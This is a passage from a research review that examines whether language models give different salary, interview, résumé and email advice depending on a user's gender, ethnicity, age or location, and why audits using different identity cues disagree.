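The strongest contrary evidence comes from a much larger study of hourly rates. In *When AI Sets Wages* (2025), Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai gave eight models the profiles of 60,000 freelancers from a leading online platform and asked for "the right hourly rate". The profiles covered six kinds of work, including bookkeeping, software development and graphic design. The models made 480,000 recommendations before the researchers varied anyone's identity. Their averages ranged from $30.72 to $45.77 an hour, while the freelancers themselves charged $23.60.

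To test for a gender gap, Cohen and colleagues removed all names and other signs of gender from the profiles. They then added an introduction with a common male or female name from the freelancer's country, such as Liam or Emma in the United States. They found no significant difference between women and men for any model, kind of work, level of experience or price range. The study had enough matched profiles to detect a gap.

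The result was fairly robust. GPT-4o's rates still showed no gender gap when the researchers told it to pay attention to the freelancer's gender and adjust the rate accordingly. A gap appeared only when they asserted that one gender charged much more and insisted that it set rates to match. It then set rates about 20% higher for men when told to favour men, and 22% higher for women when told to favour women.

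One plausible reason this study found no gaps when the others did is that it asked for the right rate, which is close to a market price. An opening request in a negotiation leaves more room for stereotypes about assertive men and accommodating women. The models also had a full description of each person's services and skills, and were setting a rate for a profile instead of advising the person. This explanation fits Geiger and colleagues' weak results for employers. It fits GPT-4's lower offers to female lawyers less well, although those prompts contained far less information.

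The study is therefore a reason to doubt that chatbots generally undervalue women's work. It is weaker evidence about coaching, because none of the freelancers in it ask for advice.

#### Location and age

Location had a large effect. When Cohen and colleagues moved American profiles to the Philippines and changed nothing else, GPT-4o's average rate fell from $71.12 to $32.81. When they moved Philippine profiles to the United States, the rate rose from $19.07 to $39.40, an increase of 107%. A forceful instruction to ignore location reduced that increase to 25%.

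The original prompt had instructed the models to take location into account, which partly explains this result. Local wages and living costs are also relevant to what a freelancer can charge. But a client who hires remotely gets the same logo or spreadsheet wherever it was made, and a freelancer in Manila who follows the advice would charge far less than an American with the same profile. Location is not the same as ethnicity, but because the models have users around the world, a rule based on location will affect people of different ethnicities very differently.

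GPT-4o also recommended 46% more for a 60-year-old than for a 22-year-old, and telling it to ignore age barely helped. The researchers had deleted all references to work experience, which left age as the only clue to it. The model may have been pricing experience, not age. (The paper gives two sets of dollar figures for this comparison, and only $25.21 and $36.80 match the percentage.)

### How far the ethnicity results go

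The studies that signalled ethnicity did so in different ways. Salinas and colleagues used names, Sorokovikova and colleagues had users state their ethnicity, and Geiger and colleagues used colleges, which they had included to test the effect of prestige. Tonneau and colleagues, cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found that different cues for the same group can reverse the direction of a bias. Two of these audits can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

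GPT-4 suggested lower salaries for Black female lawyers than for white male ones, and several models in 2025 suggested lower salaries for refugees than for expatriates. The evidence does not show that chatbots generally tell members of ethnic minorities to ask for less, but it is too thin to rule this out for particular groups. Only one of the four audits explicitly identifies candidates as Asian or Hispanic, and it reports no average dollar gaps for them.

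Newer models might do better or worse at coaching, which Vohra and Ravikiran's reassuring results did not cover. When a candidate asks for an opening salary, the 2024 and 2025 results on gender at least agree in direction with the newer American audit. There is no comparable pattern for ethnicity.

| Study | Comparison | Who got the higher figure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Men and women, no previous salary given | Men in all six prompts | $251 to $5,235 |
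| Salinas and colleagues | White and Black names, no previous salary given | Black names in four prompts, white names in two | $30 to $2,110 |
| Geiger and colleagues | "He" and "she", candidate asks | Men in all four versions | $783 to $1,324 |
| Geiger and colleagues | "He" and "she", employer asks | Men in two versions, women in two | $132 to $551, none significant |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Men and women | Usually men | Significant in 4 of 10 jobs (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
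| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Four ethnic groups | Asian highest on average, Hispanic lowest | Significant in 3 of 10 jobs (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Expatriates, migrants and refugees | Usually expatriates | Significant in 9 of 10 jobs (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Cohen and colleagues | Male and female names | Neither | No significant gap |
| Cohen and colleagues | United States and Philippines, Philippine profiles | United States | 107% (GPT-4o) |
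| Cohen and colleagues | Ages 60 and 22 | Age 60 | 46% (GPT-4o) |

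## Which signals of identity change the advice, and why do audits disagree?

Most of the salary audits above found that chatbots suggest lower figures for women. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found the opposite in one of its two models, Llama 3, which recommended slightly higher starting salaries to women than to men. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users. These gaps were small, with the largest just over $400, or less than half a percent of a $90,000 salary.

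Audits disagree partly because a model can respond differently to a name, a stated gender and a page of earlier conversation, even when all three come from the same woman.

### Earlier conversations as a cue

Kearney and colleagues gave the models people's earlier chatbot conversations without telling them anyone's gender or ethnicity. The conversations came from PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 chatbots, which also records each person's gender, ethnicity and age. The researchers put every conversation before each of 100 salary questions. For example, Llama 3 might receive a woman's chat about her values, followed by a question about the pay of a software engineer in Seattle. Each question was the same for everyone and gave the job, employer, city, education and experience, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

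This is closer to ordinary use than a persona who announces her gender, but it lacks the strict matching of an audit study. Women and men in PRISM may have talked about different subjects. The researchers controlled for age, ethnicity and type of conversation, but not topic, and they did not check whether some users had stated their gender outright. The result therefore shows that Llama 3 gave slightly higher figures after women's conversations, but not necessarily that it favoured women.

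The lower figures for Black users could partly reflect region, because the vast majority of Black participants in PRISM came from Africa and the comparison between ethnic groups did not adjust for region. This would fit the large effect of location on freelance rates that Cohen and colleagues found.

### Four ways to signal the same identity

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested the effect of the cue directly in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They expanded Kearney and colleagues' questions about pay, health and law, and sent 14.8 million requests to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The salary requests combined 100 job profiles with dozens of American cities.

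The users were Black or white and female or male. Some requests came with a note, written like a saved memory, that gave the user's first name. In others, the note stated the user's race, gender or both. A third group followed a real conversation, as in the earlier study. For race only, the researchers also rewrote the requests in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and had a native speaker check the wording.

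For each request, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. Across requests, these shifts had an average correlation of 0.98 when Black and white users had the same kind of cue, but only 0.66 when users of the same race had different kinds of cue. Answers to users with typically Black names thus resembled answers to users with typically white names more than they resembled answers to users who wrote in dialect.

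GPT-5.2's average salary figure also varied by nearly $12,000 depending on the cue, from $81,700 to $93,600, in a sample of 150 requests per condition. Repeating the same requests changed these averages by only a few hundred dollars, so chance does not explain the difference.

#### How the gender gap changes direction

The researchers divided the average figure for women by the average for men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and 0.98 means women got 2% less. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios that the cues produced for salary advice, and the equivalent gaps on a $90,000 salary.

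| Model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Women's figure minus men's, on $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.007 | −$90 to +$630 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 1.007 | −$2,160 to +$630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.976 | 1.004 | −$2,160 to +$360 |

Each model favoured men with at least one cue and women with at least one other. Tonneau and colleagues counted this as a reversal only if the two ratios' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. They found a gender reversal in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, including all three for salary. The exception was OLMo 2's legal advice.

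The strict test rules out chance as the main explanation for the reversals, but it doesn't show that they matter to users, because with up to a million salary requests per cue even tiny differences can pass. GPT-5.2's ratios differed by less than one percentage point, which no candidate would notice. The differences in the small models are more serious. Their lowest ratio was 0.976, a gap of 2.4%, compared with about 1.6% in Born and colleagues' first experiment.

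The researchers also asked how often an audit with a single cue would reach an unusual conclusion. For each combination, they recorded whether each cue favoured women, favoured men or showed no difference, and took the most common result as the reference. A single cue disagreed with that reference in 14 of 62 cases (22.6%), and for salary in 6 of 21. Some of these disagreements may be between a small gap and no gap, so Tonneau and colleagues overstate the result when they describe such an audit as getting the direction wrong.

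The majority is not necessarily right either. The researchers counted three lists of names as three separate cues, out of six or seven in total, and the lists gave nearly identical results. Names therefore did much to determine the majority, so the fact that they never disagreed with it on gender is not a strong reason to use names.

Another reason for caution about the gender results is that the names and conversations came only from Black and white people, so most cues for gender also carried information about race. A gap between Black women and Black men could look like a general gender gap even if white women and men got the same advice. The study had no Asian, Hispanic or non-binary users.

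### What else a cue tells the model

Cues differ partly because models recognise a group better from some cues than from others. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of Black users when the memory note stated their race, between 9% and 36% from their names, 10% from their dialect, and about 0.2% from their earlier conversations. A model's guess may not reflect what it uses when giving advice. Still, these results may explain why Kearney and colleagues found such small gaps, because a conversation about something else may contain very little information about the user's race.

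The models' guesses about users' race also predicted the salary figures better than the users' intended race did. All three models gave figures $339 to $1,239 higher to users they classed as Black than to those they classed as white. This is the opposite of what Kearney and colleagues found, though the $1,239 estimate, for GPT-5.2, was not statistically significant in a further check.

Audits also disagree because a cue changes the text in ways unrelated to identity. Adding an earlier conversation made the input several times longer and raised its reading level by about five school grades. Each extra grade was associated with a salary figure $254 lower in GPT-5.2's advice, or about $1,270 lower for five grades, but $400 higher in OLMo 2's. These differences may be due to something that varies with reading level, such as subject matter. Neplenbroek, Sarti and others (2026), cited by Tonneau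 and colleagues, found that the topic of earlier conversation is an important predictor of later advice.

A model can apparently disadvantage people because of how they write, without classifying them by race. OLMo 2 recommended salaries 8% lower when the request was in African American Vernacular English, or $7,200 less on a $90,000 salary. Yet when asked to guess the race of these users, it never answered "Black". Telling such a model to ignore race might therefore achieve nothing. In the other two models, no cue in the study, including dialect, lowered salary figures for Black users by more than 0.6%.

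### Why stating an identity has more effect

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, with six cues and seven models, the best known of which was GPT-4o mini. The models' 10.5 million answers include responses to 100 of Kearney and colleagues' salary questions. Some cues were a name or a stated identity, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is normally hidden from users. The other cues were conversations, which came from PRISM or from a language model playing a user. The table gives the average differences in recommended salary across all seven models.

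| Cue | Women minus men | Aged 55 and over minus 18–34 | Hispanic minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity stated in the user's message | −$835 | +$7,849 | −$1,611 |
| Identity stated in the system prompt | −$772 | +$5,286 | −$1,104 |
| Name in the user's message | −$243 | +$58 | −$62 |
| Name in the system prompt | −$56 | +$78 | −$177 |
| Real earlier conversation | −$43 | −$177 | −$89 |
| Simulated earlier conversation | −$29 | +$276 | −$90 |

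Women got lower figures with all six cues, but none of the gender gaps was significant at the researchers' 1% threshold. Their test compared all the answers for women with all those for men, without pairing answers about the same job. Pay varies far more between jobs than it did between women and men, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of $800. The averages also cover seven models, and the gap may have favored men in some and women in others, as it did in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

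The cues conflict most clearly on age. When a persona's stated age was 55 or over, the models recommended thousands of dollars more than they did to a young adult, and the differences were significant. Real conversations from people of that age had no such effect, and Kearney and colleagues found lower figures for older users. An auditor who stated people's ages would conclude that chatbots favour older candidates, while one who used their conversations could conclude the reverse. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models treat age as a sign of experience, although the questions already gave each candidate's experience.

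Personas who said they were Black got the highest figures, and those who said they were Hispanic got the lowest. Sorokovikova and colleagues also found the lowest figures for Hispanic personas, but the highest for Asian ones. In the newer study, personas who said they were Asian got figures $1,269 below those for Black personas. When names signaled ethnicity instead, the differences between ethnic groups were all under $420, and none was significant.

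The same pattern held outside salary advice. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons, covering gender, ethnicity and age across eight tasks. Differences were significant in 20 comparisons when the user's message stated the identity, in nine when real conversations conveyed it, and in one when a name in the system prompt did. The researchers think models treat a stated identity as a request to use it. This is plausible because someone who writes "I'm a 58-year-old woman" before a question usually has a reason for doing so. But it means an audit that uses stated identities may overestimate the bias most users encounter.

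Weeber and colleagues report correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96 overall, and above 0.98 for salaries, whereas Tonneau and colleagues found 0.66 across different kinds of cue. These figures differ mainly because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated only how much each cue shifted the answers. The answers correlate highly even if each cue shifts them differently, because almost any cue leaves a software engineer's salary figure above a museum educator's.

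The American audit of employment terms stated the user's gender in its first experiment, so given these findings, its $2,408 gap may be larger than the gap for users who never mention their gender. But the second experiment used only names and pronouns, and its average gap was even larger, so the choice of cue can't fully explain why the audits disagree. The models and questions differed too. The newer studies asked for a single salary figure, so they can't show whether advice on parental leave or equity depends as much on the cue.

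### Reading a user's gender from inside a model

The evidence so far comes from comparing a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also look inside an open model for an estimate of the user's gender. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the user from these activations.

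Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The training examples were short introductions in which a user either stated a characteristic, such as gender, or gave no information. They then wrote conversations in which users asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, including some on topics that people associate with a particular group. They inserted the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and applied the probe to the activations at that point.

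When users had not stated a gender, stereotypically female topics made a "female" reading significantly more likely in Gemma and Llama. When users had stated a gender but discussed topics stereotypical of another, such as a man discussing clothing design, the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

Users would probably not discover this by asking. When users who hadn't stated their identity asked directly what their gender or race was, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The assumptions appeared in answers to less direct requests, such as for a story or a recommendation. For example, in such answers Gemma referred to the wrong gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often when topics clashed with the user's stated gender.

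A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about gender, but not that the model uses it. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore changed the activations to see how the answers would change. They took the numbers that the probe associated with the user's stated group, multiplied them by a chosen factor, and added them to the activations in some of the layers. The models then referred to the stated identity more often, despite the stereotypical topics. When the factor was too large, the answers consisted only of the name of the group.

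Pushing the models towards "no information" worked much less well. Their answers to indirect questions often mentioned the stereotyped group even more than before, so it appears easier to push a model towards a user's identity than to stop it from assuming one. This is discouraging for coaching, because a user who has not mentioned her gender would want the model to make no assumption about it.

### Removing a cue's influence

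Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to remove a cue's influence instead of replacing one identity with another. They wrote pairs of conversations that covered the same topics, except that the user hinted at race, gender or age in one and made neutral remarks in the other. Both ended with a request for five film recommendations. The researchers used the difference between the model's activations in the two conversations to measure what the hints had changed inside it.

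Larger internal differences often went with larger changes in the recommendations. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama 3's response to hints that a user was Asian, but it was close to zero for some age groups. When a conversation contained hints about two characteristics, the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes.

For the intervention, Yan and colleagues averaged the internal differences for a characteristic such as gender to get a single direction, *v*, scaled to length 1. They then changed the activations, *h*, in selected layers while the model wrote its answer:

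*h′ = h − α(v · h)v*

The term *v · h* measures the activations' component along the gender direction, and *α* sets the strength of the intervention. Setting *α* to 1 removes that component exactly. Setting it to 5, the highest setting, reverses the component and makes it four times as large.

The most precise result came from Mistral 7B, where removing the gender direction lowered the share of films with stereotypical links to the user's gender by 17 percentage points and barely changed the share with links to race. But across 18 tests on three models, the targeted content fell significantly in only seven, and the other characteristic was unaffected in only three of those. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also removed much of the effect of age.

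The intervention usually moved recommendations further from those for the cued identity than an instruction to ignore demographic characteristics did, up to 9.2 times as far in Qwen3-8B. In Mistral, the instruction sometimes pushed recommendations towards the stereotype. The intervention reduced general ability only slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by at most 2.8 points at the highest setting and 0.6 points with exact removal.

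But film recommendations are a weak guide to salary advice. Someone who chats about ballet may just want films about ballet, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the topic of a hint from the identity it suggests. Removing such hints could also remove useful adaptation, such as choosing suitable films for a child.

A better test for coaching would apply the same intervention to matched requests for an opening ask. If the gap between women and men closed, the model's representation of gender would be a likely cause. If the gap remained, the model might be responding to something else in the text, as OLMo 2 seems to do with dialect. Yan and colleagues cite similar work on hiring by Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that neutralising such directions reduced bias more than instructions did.

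### What a stored profile leaves out

A chatbot with a memory feature has less need to guess about the user. In their audit of missing suggestions, Wang and colleagues measured how much stored information narrows the advice. Without any information about the user, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the suggestions useful to a given persona. It mentioned 34.2% when given a profile of the user and 66.4% when given excerpts from earlier conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 86.2% to 40.1% with a profile and to 46.4% with excerpts.

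A shorter list can still be good advice. A coach who knows a user can't relocate should leave out jobs in other cities, and five well-chosen suggestions may help more than fifteen. But the researchers counted only suggestions that suited the persona, so a model could not improve its score by listing irrelevant ones. A language model helped decide which suggestions were useful, and human annotators agreed with about 84% of those judgements.

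Wang and colleagues also compared how often a model left out a useful suggestion for personas with and without a given attribute, and found significant differences by gender, age and physical health. Suppose a model failed to mention a management course to 60% of the women and 40% of the men who would benefit from it. The gap would be 20 percentage points, but each answer could still look complete to the person reading it.

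Having models consider whether the stored information was necessary before they answered didn't solve the problem. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful suggestions from 39.1% to 45.4%, still far below the 86.5% the model reached without a profile or stored conversations. The same step was much better at stopping models from mentioning irrelevant personal details, so a chatbot can stop referring to a user's profile while the profile still shapes its advice.

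### Where the differences might come from

These experiments show which signals change the advice, but not how the models came to respond to them. The sources that Born and colleagues list include training text, preference tuning (the later training on human feedback) and the system prompt, and each of these three needs a different test.

A system prompt can't be the only source of bias. Neplenbroek and colleagues used none, and their models still made assumptions about gender. Tonneau and colleagues ran Llama and OLMo on their own computers, where no company could add hidden instructions. A system prompt could still increase or reduce bias in a consumer app, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.2 may behave differently in such an app than it did through the developer interface they used. Sending the same matched requests to one model with and without the app's system prompt would test this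 directly.

Where a cue appears may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects when the identity appeared in the user's message, while Neumann and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found more bias when it appeared in the system prompt. The placement is relevant to memory features, which could insert stored details in either place.

Training text is a plausible source of the gap because it reflects real pay gaps and includes advice written specifically for women. Researchers could test a model before preference tuning. If the gap is already there, tuning did not create it. A stronger test would be to swap the genders in passages about pay, train a second model on the altered text, and see whether the gap reverses. OLMo is a good candidate for this because its developers publish its training data.

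Preference tuning could bias advice against women or in their favor. The people who rate answers may prefer gentler advice for women, and a model would learn to give it. Developers also tune models to avoid discrimination, which might overcorrect and could explain why Llama 3 gave women slightly higher figures. Researchers could run the same audit before and after tuning, and check whether raters preferred different advice for women and men in otherwise identical cases. Kearney and colleagues also suggest comparing models with different amounts of safety tuning.

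Comparing finished models is less informative. Weeber and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to give more similar answers, especially the two Qwen models. But such models usually share both training text and tuning methods, so either could explain the similarity. For closed models, only the developers have the earlier versions needed to separate the effects of training text from those of tuning.

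## Do interview, writing and meeting advice differ too?

Chatbots often write differently for women and men, but the differences vary with the task and the wording of the request. Most of the evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024. There is less evidence on ethnicity and almost none on how chatbots advise people to behave in meetings. Differences in wording are also harder to judge than differences in salary, because a warmer cover letter could help or hurt an applicant, while the harm from an opening salary request that is $5,000 lower is obvious.

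### Interview answers

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude answer interview questions for job applicants. Each prompt gave a name and pronoun, one of 60 jobs, and one of five common questions, such as "Why should we hire you?" In the United States, women are the majority of workers in half of these jobs, and men are the majority in the other half.

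The researchers compared the answers using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that measures what share of a text's words appear on lists for themes such as achievement or emotion. They used 51 of its measures and linked 21 of them to agentic or communal stereotypes.

Answers for men were longer and contained more language about achievement and risk, while answers for women referred more to other people and to emotions. These differences were mostly in the same direction for all three models and all five questions. Even asking about the applicant's weakness made little difference, because almost 98% of the answers that the researchers checked by hand presented the weakness as a strength, such as perfectionism.

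It is hard to say whether an interviewer would notice these differences, because Kong and colleagues report which measures differed significantly and chart the ratios of the average scores but give no standard effect sizes. If they combined every name with every job and question, each model wrote at least 21,000 answers, enough to make a very small difference statistically significant. Answers written for women scored higher on about two-thirds of the measures that differed, but the gaps tended to be larger on the measures where answers for men scored higher.

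Answers also varied by job, with more language about power for law and public safety and more about social behaviour for healthcare, which may be what interviewers in these fields want to hear. As with degree subjects in the salary audits, if women and men apply for different jobs, they could get different answers on average even if the model's answers didn't depend on gender.

All three models are now old. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested a newer one, GPT-5, in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asking it to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The job titles and industries did not differ significantly by gender, but GPT-5 tended to describe women as empathetic and men as strategic and analytical. With only 24 graduates, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the jobs suggested.

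### Scoring practice interviews

A chatbot that runs a practice interview has to judge an answer before it can suggest improvements, so any bias in its scoring would affect its coaching. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, tested this kind of scoring on recorded interviews with 100 Indian students and 100 UK or Ireland residents, all looking for work. They transcribed the interviews and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, acting as recruiters, then rated each candidate from 1 to 5. Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

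The table shows GPT-4o's median scores. The last column gives the average gap left after adjusting for vocabulary, sentence length, readability, and the use of hedging and assertive words.

| Quality | Indian median | UK median | UK minus Indian, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.83 |

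Gemini also scored the Indian candidates lower, except on self-promotion, where the difference was not significant.

These gaps do not prove that the models undervalue Indian English. The Indian candidates were all aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. That could explain why the gap was largest for storytelling. Everyone in the UK group spoke English as a first language, and the transcription software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Rao and colleagues also did not compare the scores with those of human recruiters, who might have ranked the candidates similarly.

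Long sentences and very simple language were each associated with lower scores. Hedging words such as "maybe" and assertive words such as "clearly" made no significant difference, so coaching candidates to sound more certain would probably not have raised their scores much.

The researchers also found no robust differences in GPT-4o's scores when they inserted new names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest different genders, castes and regions. If the models are biased, they seem to respond to how candidates speak, so hiding a name would not help. Rao and colleagues warn that coaching tools with the same tendencies could push candidates towards Western styles of speech. Such advice might still raise a candidate's score if the employer uses a similar model.

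### Recommendation letters

Research on job applications began with recommendation letters. These are meant to describe someone other than the writer, but a user may ask for a draft about herself to give to a referee. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, write letters from short biographies with the names and genders swapped. They used a classifier to measure the share of agentic sentences in each letter.

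Both models wrote more agentic letters for men. The paper reports test statistics instead of effect sizes, but if ChatGPT's 6,028 letters were split evenly by gender, the gap was about 0.27 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a random letter for a man would be more agentic than a random letter for a woman about 58% of the time. ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive, but the difference in formality was not significant at the 5% level.

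The models added claims that weren't in the biographies, and these additions were more stereotyped than the letters as a whole. In ChatGPT's letters for women, the invented parts were less agentic. One praised a woman's "easygoing nature", while the letter for a man with the same biography mentioned "natural talent". A user who supplies plenty of detail leaves less for the model to invent, though Wan and colleagues found differences even with a full biography.

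A second audit makes the pattern less clear. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *What's in a Name?*, had assistants generate 1,400 letters with GPT-3.5 through the ChatGPT website, as ordinary users would. They compared 100 female and 100 male names on six prompts. Women's letters had more communal language than men's on four of the prompts. They had less agentic language than men's for an "early career award", but more for an "outstanding biological scientist career achievement and innovation award".

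The choice of measure also matters. LIWC's "clout" score is meant to capture confident, high-status language, and Kong and colleagues count it as agentic. Kaplan and colleagues found more clout in women's letters on five of the six prompts and interpreted it as a paternalistic tone. Social words and words like "we" raise the score, while words like "I" lower it, so a letter that calls a woman a friend to the whole team can score high without making her sound powerful.

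### Résumés

ChatGPT has also made women look less experienced. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés in June 2024. The prompts gave only one of 54 occupations and one of 32 names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and implied age.

On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. The model made women younger and men older than applicants without a name. US census data show no such age difference between women and men in the workforce.

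The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women. But with occupation and name held constant, each year of age added only about 0.04 points, so the 1.6-year gap alone would hardly change a score. Young women also scored higher than young men, so the model did not simply favor men.

GPT-4o mini had to invent all of these work histories. A user who pastes in her own CV gives the model real dates and would probably notice a wrong one. An assumption the user can't see could do more harm, for example if a chatbot treats a woman as junior and suggests less senior jobs to her. Such an assumption might also contribute to lower salary figures, but it can't fully explain them, because several of the salary audits stated the candidate's age or experience.

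The differences can be much subtler when models have real information to work from. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 German and Turkish names. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several Qwen 3 models turned every combination into a résumé. Unlike the earlier audits of letters, this study found no consistent difference in agentic or communal language.

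Yet a simple classifier could often tell women's résumés from men's, even after the researchers had removed names and neutralised gendered word endings. It was right for 82.5% of GPT-4o mini's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of those from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 50% for guessing. The best clue was the word for "specialist". The models tended to use the gender-neutral *Fachkraft* for women, while for men GPT-4o mini tended to use *Fachmann* and Gemini *Profi*.

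This looks more like a habit of German grammar than a judgement about ability, and few recruiters would care which word a résumé uses. A screening program trained on past hiring decisions might still learn to treat the words differently. Leininger and colleagues did not test for that, and they note that being able to infer someone's gender is not evidence of discrimination. They suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt, which is easy to do.

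Using a Turkish rather than a German name made almost no difference to the résumés. The same classifier guessed ethnicity correctly for 50% to 52% of the résumés from these three models, which is about what chance would produce. This is reassuring about one minority in one country, but there is little other evidence on ethnicity because the recommendation-letter studies compared only women and men.

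### Emails and the way people ask for them

Women and men may also get different drafts because they phrase their requests differently. Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested this in *It's How You Ask* with 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One style had features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and expressive adjectives. The other was more direct, as men's language tends to be.

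Four models then answered both versions. They generally replied to the women's style with shorter words and text that was easier to read. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal. The effects were weakest for resignation letters, of which there were few.

In a follow-up, the researchers told the model to sign off with a typically female or male name. The table shows GPT-4's averages from this experiment, combining both kinds of name.

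| GPT-4's reply | Women's style | Men's style |
|---|---|---|
| Email: words | 201 | 212 |
| Email: US school grade needed to read it | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Job application: words | 284 | 284 |
| Job application: US school grade needed to read it | 13.3 | 13.7 |

GPT-4's emails were significantly shorter in reply to women's style in the main experiment, but not in the follow-up. Job applications were equally long for both styles. Van Koevering and Field's description of the replies to women's style as shorter therefore holds at most for GPT-4's emails. The differences in reading level were significant but amounted to less than half a school year.

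The name in the sign-off had no significant effect on any of these measures. The models' replies were no more polite or assertive for one style than for the other, even though the women's-style requests contained at least seven times as many politeness markers.

#### Mirroring or gender?

Van Koevering and Field tested whether models simply copy the user's style by checking how well the features of a request predicted the same features of the reply. The request explained at most 34% of the variation in any measure, and no more than about 8% for formality, politeness and assertiveness. They conclude that copying can't account for the differences, but this doesn't follow. Replies vary mainly because the tasks do, and the gap between the two styles is only a small part of that variation, so copying could explain most of the gap even if it explains little of the total variation.

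The politeness result is better evidence, since a model that copied everything would have copied politeness too. The researchers also estimated that hedges and similar words the model carried over into its reply explained only part of the gap.

One suggestion is that models may use writing style as a stand-in for gender. The sign-off experiment gives little support for this, because a model that adjusted its writing for women should also have reacted to a woman's name. A classifier identified the style of the request from Llama 3.2 3B's internal representations with 98.8% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. The simplest explanation is that the models respond to hedging and indirectness whoever uses them. A man who writes this way would then be affected too, but women would be affected more often if they do so more often.

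The rewritten requests may also exaggerate the effect. Email requests rewritten in the women's style had nine hedges on average, whereas the researchers found hedges in only about 5% of real WildChat requests. One rewritten request for a better cover letter included "It's quite important to make it sound more engaging, don't you think?", while the direct version was "Make this first cover letter better." Human raters gave the women's-style requests 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the men's style and 4.37 for real requests. Odd prompts could therefore explain some of the difference in the replies.

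The models tested were also modest: GPT-4 (from 2023), Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Newer models may be better at working out what a document needs however the user asks for it, but the study can't show whether they are.

#### Is a plainer email worse?

Plainer emails are often better. Longer words don't help a colleague find a time for a meeting, and a difference of a third of a school grade is too small for most readers to notice. Formality matters more in a job application, where an employer may take it as a sign of competence.

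Van Koevering and Field tested such impressions on a small scale by having GPT-4 compare pairs of documents it had written, 78 pairs for job applications and 27 for resignations. It judged the writer of the men's-style version more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the women's-style version more competent in 11, with 67 ties. This suggests a slight disadvantage for the women's style, but the judge was a model rather than a person, and the comparison included no emails.

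Plainer writing may slightly lower an applicant's score when a model does the screening. In Rao and colleagues' analysis of interviews, each extra point on a 100-point scale of reading ease was associated with a hireability score 0.016 lower. GPT-4's job applications differed by about 3.6 points between the two styles, which would correspond to about 0.06 on the five-point hireability scale. This is only a rough indication, because it applies a result from spoken interviews to written applications.

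### Meetings, feedback and conflict

Searches of recent preprints found no audit of what chatbots tell women and men, or people of different ethnicities, about speaking up in meetings, dealing with interruptions, giving feedback or disagreeing with a manager. Such an audit may exist elsewhere. Born and colleagues studied only job offer negotiations. Some of Van Koevering and Field's requests were for emails about meetings, but none were for advice on how to behave in one.

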